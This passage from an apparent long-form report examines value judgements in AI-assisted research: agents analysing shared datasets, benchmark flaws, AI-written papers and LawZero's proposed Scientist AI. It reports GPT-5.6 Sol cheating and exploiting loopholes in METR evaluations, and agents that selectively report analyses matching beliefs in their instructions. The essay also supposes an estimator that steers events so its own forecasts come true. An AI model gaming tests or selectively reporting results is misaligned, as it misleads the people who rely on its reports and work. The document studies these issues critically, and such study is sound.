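Some of these failures break rules that nearly all machine-learning researchers accept. Choosing by test score is one such failure, because luck on a test set doesn't carry over to new cases. If 100 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing, the best of them will probably get more than 60 right, but it will get only about 50 right on 100 new ones. Secretly replacing the supplied data and ignoring the measures named in the task also break accepted rules. People with very different moral views can agree that these are failures.

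An auditor looking for such breaches needs more than the paper. Luo and colleagues gave a language model a set of projects, half of which contained a particular fault. It classified 51.4 per cent correctly from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74.0 per cent when it also had the code and logs. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. The team had planted some of the faults, so these figures may not apply to faults that arise naturally.

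The request left other choices open, such as which four datasets to use. Agent Laboratory tends to take the first four. This is hardly a value judgement, but it can change the finding, and readers may assume there was a reason for the choice. Luo and colleagues think a system should consider how difficult, diverse and representative the datasets are. Researchers can weigh these qualities differently. Someone who wants a program for routine screening might prefer typical datasets, while someone who wants to know where the program fails would prefer hard ones.

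The AI Scientist v2's tendency to choose easy datasets is a borderline case. No instruction ruled them out, but a paper that tests a method mainly on easy data without saying so will mislead its readers. A better specification could require results on all 20 datasets and both measures.

### One dataset, many analysts

Analysts can follow every accepted rule and still disagree. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 research teams used the same data about football matches to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence that they were and nine did not.

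An invented example shows how careful teams can reach different results. Suppose defenders get three red cards per 1,000 matches and attackers get one, whatever their skin colour. If dark-skinned players play three quarters of their matches in defence and light-skinned players play half of theirs there, dark-skinned players get 2.5 red cards per 1,000 matches and light-skinned players get 2. A team that compares these overall rates finds a gap of 25 per cent, while a team that compares players in the same position finds none. Comparing players in the same position is better for finding out whether referees are biased, while comparing overall rates is better for finding out whether dark-skinned players are sent off more often for any reason, including prejudiced coaches putting them in defence.

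Bertran and colleagues repeated this kind of study with language-model agents, which cost far less than research teams. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the football one. Agents working on the same dataset were given the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate. An AI auditor running on one of the four models checked their work and passed 3,303 analyses, or 67 per cent. Even among the analyses that passed, agents studying a US election survey disagreed about whether an effect was positive or negative. They had adjusted for different factors and made different choices about whether to combine surveys from different years. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that even repeated runs of one model with identical settings can give different results.

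Instructions also affected the results. Agents told to find the strongest possible support for the hypothesis by whatever means supported it more often than agents told to be sceptical of it, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent an opinion could be enough to affect the result it reported. They ran 160 agents on four questions, such as whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent then tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

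For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams who had analysed the same survey. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changed with each percentage-point rise in the share of immigrants. Estimates from pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed on average by 2.8 percentage points. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 2.0 points, about 72 per cent of the human gap before rounding. A gap of 0.8 points remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and support for welfare.

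An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. The logs, however, show that agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and the agents then tended to report analyses that suited their beliefs. One anti-immigration agent took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent got almost the same estimate, suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and adjusted for them. The adjustment may well have been right, but the agents looked for problems mainly in results they did not expect.

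The long search may also explain why opinions mattered more in this study than in the one by Bertran and colleagues, since the gap was close to zero after one round. A person who wants a particular answer can now run such a search quickly and cheaply, as each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Miao and colleagues suggest also using inexpensive analyses by agents to expose selective reporting. Their "m-value" is the probability that a plausible analysis of the data would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported. If 30 of 1,000 plausible analyses by agents give such a result, the m-value is 0.03. By this measure, 13.5 per cent of the human analyses in the immigration study gave results among the most extreme 5 per cent of plausible results.

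A low m-value is a reason to ask how an analyst reached a result, but it isn't the probability that the result is wrong. If 970 analyses ignore an important factor, the 30 that include it may be the only good ones. Someone also has to decide which analyses are plausible, and people with different views of immigration may disagree about that too.

A detailed specification can reduce the spread of estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it at their discretion. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate. This shows that others can repeat the team's analysis, but not that its method was better than those of the other 28 teams.

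### When the score depends on what counts as success

METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

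GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, R&D World reports. It was 71 hours if METR discarded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate was extremely uncertain (13 to 11,400 hours) because discarding those runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

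The rule for scoring cheating can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model honestly solves three of ten long tasks, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those runs and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second and shorter than it under the third.

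Each rule suits a different question. An employer who wants to know what work they can safely hand over should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about what the model could achieve by any means may learn more from counting it as success, at least where the same trick would work outside the test. Discarding the runs is meant to estimate how often the model would have succeeded honestly, but this assumes that the tasks the model cheated on were no harder for it than the rest. "Cheating" is also a thick concept, like "cruel", so METR must define it before applying any of the rules.

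Coding benchmarks can misjudge whether a model has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault or add a feature in real software, and a program then runs tests on the result. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. According to a summary by the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or instructions of 82 (59.4 per cent). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. A test could do this if, for example, it looked for a date-sorting function under a name that the instructions never mentioned.

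If the tests for all 82 tasks rejected every solution that followed the instructions, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. The tasks also came from public code that may have been in the models' training data, so a model could pass a faulty test by reproducing the original solution, and a higher score might reflect more memorisation.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement.

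Most of these faults are plain mistakes, such as a formal theorem that doesn't match what its author meant. Hardly anyone wants a test to reject working software because a function has an unexpected name. METR's difficulty is different because people who fully understand how the model behaved can still reasonably disagree about how to score it. Vague tasks fall between the two. If the instructions don't specify whether the oldest date goes first, the test's author has chosen an order for everyone who takes it.

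### Why the authors rejected both papers

Software tests can check whether code works, but not whether research is worth publishing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore used human judges. The team took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave it to an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then reviewed the results.

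In one project, the agents studied whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. In the other, they studied how to build an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of prediction program becomes much less accurate on new data. The agents surveyed the literature, did all the engineering, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The team had to fix only one bug in the software that ran them. But the reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections.

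Several of the reviewers' objections were about correctness. The agent working on the alarm tried a handful of signals from inside the prediction program, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal could be. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". The alarm the agent recommended instead did fairly well on artificial changes to the data, but on real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

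The personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words associated with it. David Africa, the other reviewer, thought this might be circular, because a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would seem to have changed personality. He also noted that the results for five hand-picked traits did not extend to a set of ten.

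Other objections were about the value of the work. Nguyen thought the recommended alarm largely repeated earlier researchers' work. Africa couldn't see what practical or scientific problem the personality paper solved, since by its own account its approach was no better than an existing one. Both objections would hold even if everything in the papers were true. The reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, which makes a paper less useful and harder to check.

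The request reflected the researchers' view of what is worth knowing. They wanted an alarm that depended on some special feature of this kind of prediction program, but the agent ended up recommending one that would also work with other kinds. A company that simply needed an alarm might not mind that, though it would certainly object to the figure of 0.60.

The agents had AI tools review their drafts, and the tools raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Narrowing a false general claim can make it true, but doesn't make it interesting. The AI reviews also listed fatal problems among minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important. The agents also had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge may have pushed one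 agent towards a paper about what doesn't work.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. They repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, and they plan to test newer models.

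Judgements of worth are also less stable than the scores suggest. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. That is good reason to doubt a narrow rejection, but much less reason to doubt Nguyen's objection that the failure of a few signals doesn't rule out the others.

### Proxies chosen knowingly and unawares

The trait measure was a proxy for something the agent could not measure directly. Researchers often have to use proxies, and the philosopher Boge argues in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* that it matters whether they know what they give up by doing so. His "epistemic alignment problem" is how to match a program's objective to the ultimate aim of the research, which may be truth, knowledge or understanding. These are all epistemic values, so a program can have the wrong objective even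 when no moral or political question arises.

The developers of AlphaFold2, the version of AlphaFold that Boge discusses, knowingly chose a proxy as its training objective. Biologists who study protein folding want to know what shape a protein ends up with, which forces shape it, and how it folds so quickly. The developers trained AlphaFold2 mainly to reduce the distance between the predicted and real positions of atoms, and its objective doesn't require it to explain the folding. Boge doesn't find this very worrying, because the predictions are valuable in themselves, everyone can see what is missing, and researchers can look for the explanation separately.

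One example of researchers adopting a proxy without realizing it comes from particle physics. Physicists trained programs to compress and rebuild images of ordinary particle jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. They expected the programs to rebuild unfamiliar jets badly, so a bad copy might be a sign of new physics. Early results were promising. But when Finke and colleagues trained a program on the supposedly unusual jets and tested it on the ordinary ones, it failed to flag the ordinary jets as unfamiliar.

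The supposedly unusual images were more complex, and the program had only been detecting complexity. This was partly because its objective was to reduce the squared error of each pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the copy is 10 per cent too dark, the squared error is 100. If a pixel has a brightness of 5 and the copy leaves it out, the squared error is only 25. The program therefore concentrated on bright pixels. The physicists could have spent years searching for new particles with a program that only detected complex images.

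Some people may not realize that a measure is a proxy. A coding benchmark's developers know that it scores software by whether it passes the tests, but before the audits many users probably assumed that passing the tests meant solving the problem. People who know about a proxy can still disagree about whether it is acceptable. A drug company may need only a protein's predicted shape, while a biologist who wants to understand folding will treat that prediction as a starting point.

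Swapping things that shouldn't affect the result is a good way to find hidden proxies. Finke and colleagues swapped the ordinary and unusual images, and Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores. The water company could similarly ask one agent to show that the new version of its toxicity program is better and another to show that the old one is. If both succeed using the same 1,000 compounds, the company still has to decide what it means by "better".

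## Building a predictor without preferences

The agents in Miao and colleagues' immigration study tended to report analyses that suited the opinions in their instructions. Some researchers hope to avoid this by building an AI system that has no preference about the answer. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied "oracle AI", a highly capable system that would only answer questions. The same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a useful adviser still needs a criterion for good advice. Google Maps can use travel time, which is easy to calculate. A tool that suggests plans for cleaning up a river has to pick a few out of millions, and it would pick different plans depending on whether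 it ranked them by cost, speed or the number of jobs lost.

The Scientist AI is a recent design in this tradition from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave an overview of it in March in *The Scientist AI*, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed in the summer with a long technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier work on oracles was about containing a superintelligence once it existed. They want to train a system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Its core gives probabilities rather than advice, so a user who wants the best plan for the river has to state what makes a plan good.

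### How the design works

LawZero would begin by rewriting the training data, a step it calls contextualization. Each claim would become a record of who made it, when and where. For example, the data would record that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though the claim itself is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven statements would enter the data as facts. The system would have to infer whether everything else is true.

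Suppose a factory announces that its solvent is harmless, as it would 99 per cent of the time if this were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. Someone who began with a probability of 50 per cent should raise it only to about 52 per cent. If an independent laboratory that is right nine times in ten then agrees, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. A thousand websites that copied the factory's announcement should add almost nothing, but they would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim.

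Someone still has to decide what counts as a direct measurement. If a pathologist's tumour count enters the data as a fact, the system would take the pathologist's classification of borderline growths as given. Bengio and colleagues would treat most sources as claims by default, which helps, but they also let designers treat some scientific statements as facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", which hardly anyone would dispute. For a newer finding, the designers would have to decide how much evidence is enough, which is the decision that interested Rudner.

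The next component is the estimator, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the estimator returns 0.05. Its target is the probability that Bayes' rule would give after updating on all the data. Bayes' rule requires a starting probability for every theory, and Bengio and colleagues suggest favouring theories with shorter descriptions, much as the Robot Scientist did. If each extra binary digit halves the starting probability, a theory whose description is ten digits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable.

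A separate generator proposes hypotheses, lines of argument and causal explanations. For a mathematical conjecture, it might sketch a proof, and the estimator would then judge how likely each step is to be correct. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, because the estimator checks whatever it proposes. This works perfectly if the estimator's probabilities are consistent with one another, since averaging over any complete set of explanations then gives the same answer. With a less reliable estimator, the generator's choice of explanations can affect the answer. If it suggests two ways in which the solvent might damage the liver and never mentions the kidneys, the estimator may underestimate the danger.

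Consequence invariance is meant to prevent preferences by requiring that training give the estimator no signal about the effects of its predictions. Without this rule, developers might reward forecasts that come true after people have read them. The estimator could then learn to make its forecasts come true, as a footballer who predicts his own team's loss can play badly on purpose. Under the rule, developers also can't choose between versions of the estimator based on how well each version's forecasts did in use.

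The estimator still has to account for performative predictions, which change what they predict. LawZero would therefore train it on questions such as how likely a bank is to fail if the system announces a 5 per cent chance of failure, and how likely if it announces 90 per cent. Each question fixes the announcement, so training doesn't reward the estimator for picking one that will come true. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that making these answers accurate is an open problem. A bank receives only one forecast, so nobody sees what would have happened after a different one.

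Sometimes two forecasts would both be accurate. Suppose a bank's customers ignore any forecast that puts its chance of failing below 50 per cent, and the chance is then 5 per cent. A higher forecast makes them withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Both 5 and 90 per cent would therefore be accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to 50 per cent, the system would announce 90 and probably ruin the bank. Bengio and colleagues instead let separate, audited software choose, and allow it to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm. That preference is a value judgement, although it is written in code that people can inspect.

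### What LawZero has built so far

Most of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for attributing claims to sources but have no finished method. They also leave the exact training objective open and report no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and mentions proposed experiments. One experiment on LawZero's *Research* page found that language models can detect disturbances to their own internal numbers, but it used ordinary models and so did not test the Scientist AI.

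In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and its system will first be used to block risky actions by other AI systems. Bengio said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

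### Can a system understand the world without preferring anything?

Fornasiere and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with physics. The laws of gravity predict where an apple will fall, and the prediction is the same whether the person asleep under the tree is a saint or a murderer. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same comparison. *Introducing LawZero*, also by Bengio, adds that a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one. If understanding harmful goals doesn't require having them, a system could in principle understand everything without wanting anything.

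The analogy to gravity seems right but incomplete. The laws of gravity apply to every apple, while an estimator has limited data and computing power, so its developers have to decide which questions it should answer well. The analogy supports the view that a predictor can lack preferences about what happens in the world, but it doesn't show that people can build one without acting on their own preferences.

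Bengio and colleagues turn the absence of preferences into a mathematical condition. Swapping the labels of futures that were equally likely from the start should leave the estimator's probabilities unchanged. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and announced forecasts can influence its direction. If nothing else distinguishes up from down, an estimator that gives a 70 per cent chance of "up" when the counter is at −3 must give a 30 per cent chance of "up" at +3. An estimator that steered the counter towards +5 would forecast "up" in both places and fail. One that steered it back to 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition misses such preferences and is only as neutral as the starting probabilities.

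Training might also produce a dangerous estimator by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous estimators among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

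They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, an estimator that screens a chatbot's messages must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each error independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the chance could be much higher. If a single misconception about mental illness caused all 10,000 errors, and 1 per cent of estimators shared it, 1 per cent of estimators would be dangerous. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, although researchers could disprove a low value of R by finding many dangerous estimators.

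### Does choosing a scoring rule take a value judgement?

To train an estimator, developers need a scoring rule, which penalizes each forecast according to what happened. Under logarithmic loss, a common rule, the penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the estimator gave to what happened. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a classifier trained with this rule has no goal, because the rule is a natural consequence of making observations. They think a classifier does have a preference if its developers count one class double.

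Suppose a classifier can't tell 100 compounds apart, and 20 of them are toxic. Under logarithmic loss, its best prediction for each is a 20 per cent chance of toxicity. If the developers count every toxic compound twice, its best prediction becomes 40 out of 120, or 33 per cent. A regulator who fears missing a poison may prefer the higher number, but it is wrong. The regulator could be equally cautious by keeping the 20 per cent estimate and acting at a lower threshold, as Jeffrey recommended in his reply to Rudner.

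The choice between two standard scoring rules is less clear. Suppose ten compounds are all toxic. Forecaster A gave each a 0.65 probability of toxicity, while Forecaster B gave nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.01. Squared error, another common rule, gives a penalty of (1 − q)² when an event forecast with probability q happens.

| Average penalty | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 0.43 | 0.47 |
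| Squared error | 0.123 | 0.098 |

A lower penalty is better, so logarithmic loss favours A and squared error favours B. Logarithmic loss penalises B's one confident mistake heavily. If B had given the tenth compound 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the logarithmic penalty for that forecast would have doubled from 4.6 to 9.2, while the squared error would have risen only from 0.98 to just under 1.

LawZero could reply that both rules reward the true probabilities. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected squared error is:

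p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by setting q equal to p. The expected logarithmic loss, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also lowest when q equals p. A perfect estimator would therefore get the best possible expected score under either rule, and the rules can differ only in how they rank imperfect estimators. Bengio and colleagues require only that the Bayesian probabilities be the unique optimum of the training objective, so either rule would be acceptable.

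But any estimator that LawZero can build will be imperfect, and its developers may well have to choose between versions like A and B. Which is more useful depends on the user. If the water company filters out any compound with more than a 0.1 probability of being toxic, it will filter all ten using A's forecasts but miss one using B's. If it filters only above 0.7, it will filter none using A's forecasts and nine using B's.

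The statistician Mark Schervish worked out the general connection between scoring rules and thresholds in 1989. Suppose that a user loses 1 − c by missing a poison and c by raising a false alarm, which makes c the right threshold for that user. Averaging the user's loss with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1 gives half the squared error. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 gives logarithmic loss. Choosing a scoring rule is therefore similar to assuming something about how bad the eventual users will find each kind of mistake.

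Logarithmic loss has a special claim to neutrality because it always ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, and so agrees with Bayes' rule. This is probably what Fornasiere and colleagues mean by a natural consequence of making observations. A gave the ten results together a probability of 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3 per cent, and B gave them 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.9 per cent. Someone who had thought A's and B's probabilities equally likely to be correct should now favour A's by about 60 to 40. Agreement with Bayes' rule is a good epistemic reason for using logarithmic loss when one of the candidates may be correct. When both are known to be wrong, the company still has to decide which kind of error is more acceptable.

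The developers must also decide how often to train on each kind of question. Suppose one version of the estimator is off by 0.1 on questions about drinking water and by 0.3 on questions about industrial waste, and another version has these errors the other way round. With squared error and equal weights, they tie. If drinking water gets three quarters of the weight, the first version's average excess penalty is 0.03 and the second's is 0.07. The weights therefore influence which questions a finite estimator answers well. They don't bias any answer the way counting toxic compounds twice does, because the true probability is still the best answer to every question.

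Bengio and colleagues require a minimum weight for questions about harm. An estimator trained this way might still have no preferences about the world, which is what matters for safety. But someone whose questions received little weight, such as the owner of the waste site, could reasonably complain that other people's priorities had made the answers less reliable.

### Asking whether an action will cause harm

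Fornasiere and colleagues list questions that a finished system might answer. One is whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, and another is "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" The word "harm" both describes and evaluates, so a forecast that uses it is close to what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim.

For safety, the design relies on a guardrail that checks each answer before release. The guardrail uses the estimator to compare the chance of harm if the system gives the answer with the chance if it gives no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator estimates that the steps have a 55 per cent chance of working and that releasing this figure has a 30 per cent chance of leading to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

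The comparison is harder when people disagree about what harm is. Suppose an official asks whether the solvent is toxic, and the answer is likely to lead to a ban that prevents three cancers and puts 150 people out of work. The estimator can forecast both effects, but whether the answer would cause harm depends on whether losing a job is a harm and whether preventing the cancers makes up for the job losses.

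Bengio and colleagues agree that defining the harmful event is "a normative decision" and want people to make it. They say a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition is enough, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But they also require questions about harm to have a minimum weight, so the definition affects training too.

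They hope that the estimator can handle vague wording by considering several meanings at once. Suppose it gives 60 per cent weight to a reading of "harm" that covers only physical injury and 40 per cent to one that includes losing a livelihood. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent under the first reading and 50 per cent under the second, the combined chance is about 21 per cent. This is a sensible precaution if the designers had one meaning in mind and expressed it badly. If factory workers and anglers use the word differently on purpose, the weights can record how common each usage is, but they don't determine whose usage the guardrail should follow.

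The guardrail's calculation involves a further value judgement. It measures the increase in the logarithm of the odds of harm, which for small risks depends on how many times larger the risk becomes. An increase from one in a million to two in a million counts about the same as an increase from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, unless the designers set a floor below which they ignore differences. Someone who counts expected victims would consider the second increase 10,000 times worse. The calculation also treats silence as the safe option, which is wrong if a doctor asks for the dose of an antidote. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

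None of this shows that the estimator needs moral preferences. LawZero points out that the estimator could predict whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. Even if Putnam was right that applying such words requires understanding the evaluation behind them, the estimator could understand that evaluation without sharing it, as a historian can understand what shocked the Victorians without being shocked. The system can record that someone said torture was wrong, and Bengio and colleagues' accuracy guarantee covers statements like that. They don't guarantee that its probabilities for moral claims themselves would converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing.

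### What the designers leave to people

Fornasiere and colleagues, citing Longino among others, accept that human interests rightly shape science, and call this partiality "a condition of responsibility". They propose a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure that AI can handle that responsibility, and they don't present it as a model for human scientists.

The system also doesn't choose experiments. Given the straight line and the curve that both fitted the rat data, it would average their predictions without testing which was right. With equal weight on each, it would predict half an extra tumour per thousand rats at 1 milligram. The Robot Scientist would have looked for the cheapest informative test. A laboratory could ask the Scientist AI what each test would probably reveal, but the laboratory would have to decide whether the answer was worth the money and the animals.

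People would also have to control access, because a predictor without goals can still help someone with bad goals. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask only for facts, not for what someone would say, and they could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out questions that break these restrictions, along with any others likely to cause significant harm. Read literally, the second restriction would also stop the water company from asking whether the factory would switch to a worse solvent after a ban.

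## How research programmes build in value judgements

LawZero has to choose a scoring rule before it can train its predictor. Most developers never make such a choice, because they test their tools on a benchmark that somebody else built. They adopt the builder's decisions about what to test and how to score it, usually without discussing them.

Suppose a university publishes a benchmark of 1,000 compounds, each with the result of a 96-hour fish test, and scores toxicity predictors by accuracy. It chose fish because the data were free. The first tool scores 80 per cent. The next team uses the same benchmark to show that its tool is better, and reviewers come to expect the comparison. Five years later there are forty tools, and the newest team claims the best toxicity prediction yet, although all forty tools predict the deaths of fish. If the water company picks the top one to protect people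 from cancer, it relies on the university's choice of fish, which none of the last 39 teams had any reason to defend.

Training rewards and funding calls can also build in value judgements. When developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, every product built on that model inherits the raters' idea of a good answer. If a funding agency asks for a 10 per cent improvement on the standard benchmark, a team that wants to replace the benchmark can't apply.

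### What benchmarks share with IQ tests

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares machine-learning benchmarks with intelligence tests. Both consist of a set of scored tasks, often with a rule for combining the scores into a ranking. Intelligence is also a thick concept, since calling someone intelligent is a form of praise.

Someone has to choose the tasks in an intelligence test. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties. A test for choosing ships' navigators would probably have used different tasks. Some psychologists try to avoid the problem of choosing tasks by studying *g*, a statistical factor that captures how far people who do well at one mental task also do well at others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Psychologists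 still disagree about how many narrower abilities there are and what to call them, and they worry that *g* itself may vary with the set of tasks.

Psychologists also have to show that an intelligence test measures something worth measuring. They often do this by showing that IQ predicts health and success at school and work. Whether it does is a factual question, but they choose these outcomes because people care about them.

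The choice of tasks and weights can decide which language model comes top. Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks, and the last is spotting abusive messages. Model A scores 90 on the first seven and 50 on the last, while Model B scores 84 on all eight. If every task has the same weight, A wins by 85 to 84. If abusive messages count double, B wins by 84 to about 81. Equal weighting is also a choice, because it treats spotting abuse as exactly as important as each of the other tasks. SuperGLUE, a well-known benchmark of eight language tasks, uses equal weights to produce its single score.

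Choices like these become harder to reverse as people adapt to them, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call path dependence. For example, two equally able pupils might score 99 and 101 on a test with a pass mark of 100. If the school then gives the second pupil better teaching, that pupil could be far ahead five years later. The test would seem to have predicted who would do well, although the school caused the difference by acting on the scores.

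Something similar may happen to types of AI system. If a benchmark suits one type, researchers invest in that type, engineers write software for it, and it does better on the next benchmark. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, re-examine the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. People often attribute this rise to its success in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The contest supplied more than a million labelled photographs, which favoured researchers who could afford the computing and methods that improve with large amounts of data.

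Path dependence is a causal claim that is hard to test. Neural networks may have become dominant largely because they work better. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say nobody knows whether other kinds of model would do as well with the same investment. They conclude that developers can compare models as they are now or estimate how they would compare after equal investment, and that the facts don't determine which comparison to use.

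They think that once researchers have chosen the tasks and the standards of validity, and decided what to do about path dependence, only epistemic values should count in evaluating the results. This leaves a large area for neutral research, but it starts later in the process than many benchmark users assume.

### What machine-learning papers say they value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known count of a whole field's values. It covers 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all before ChatGPT, so the count is now largely a historical record.

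Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, sentence by sentence. They defined a value as a property that people consider desirable in machine-learning research, and recorded every value for which a sentence praised the work. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature. They then read ten papers together, adding values as they found them, and continued to add more as they read the rest. In total they annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values. These were the most common:

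| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight mentioned no need in society, and only four made a rigorous case that the research would meet one. Ninety-eight didn't mention that the work could do harm, although some of the papers were about identifying people in images or swapping faces in them.

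Most of the values in the table look technical, but Birhane and colleagues argue that the papers define them in ways that mainly benefit already powerful people and organisations. Performance, for instance, almost always meant the average over all cases, weighted equally. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test cases come from one group of people and 50 from another. A program that is right 98 per cent of the time for the large group and 38 per cent for the small one has an accuracy of 95 per cent, so it beats a program that is right 93 per cent of the time for both.

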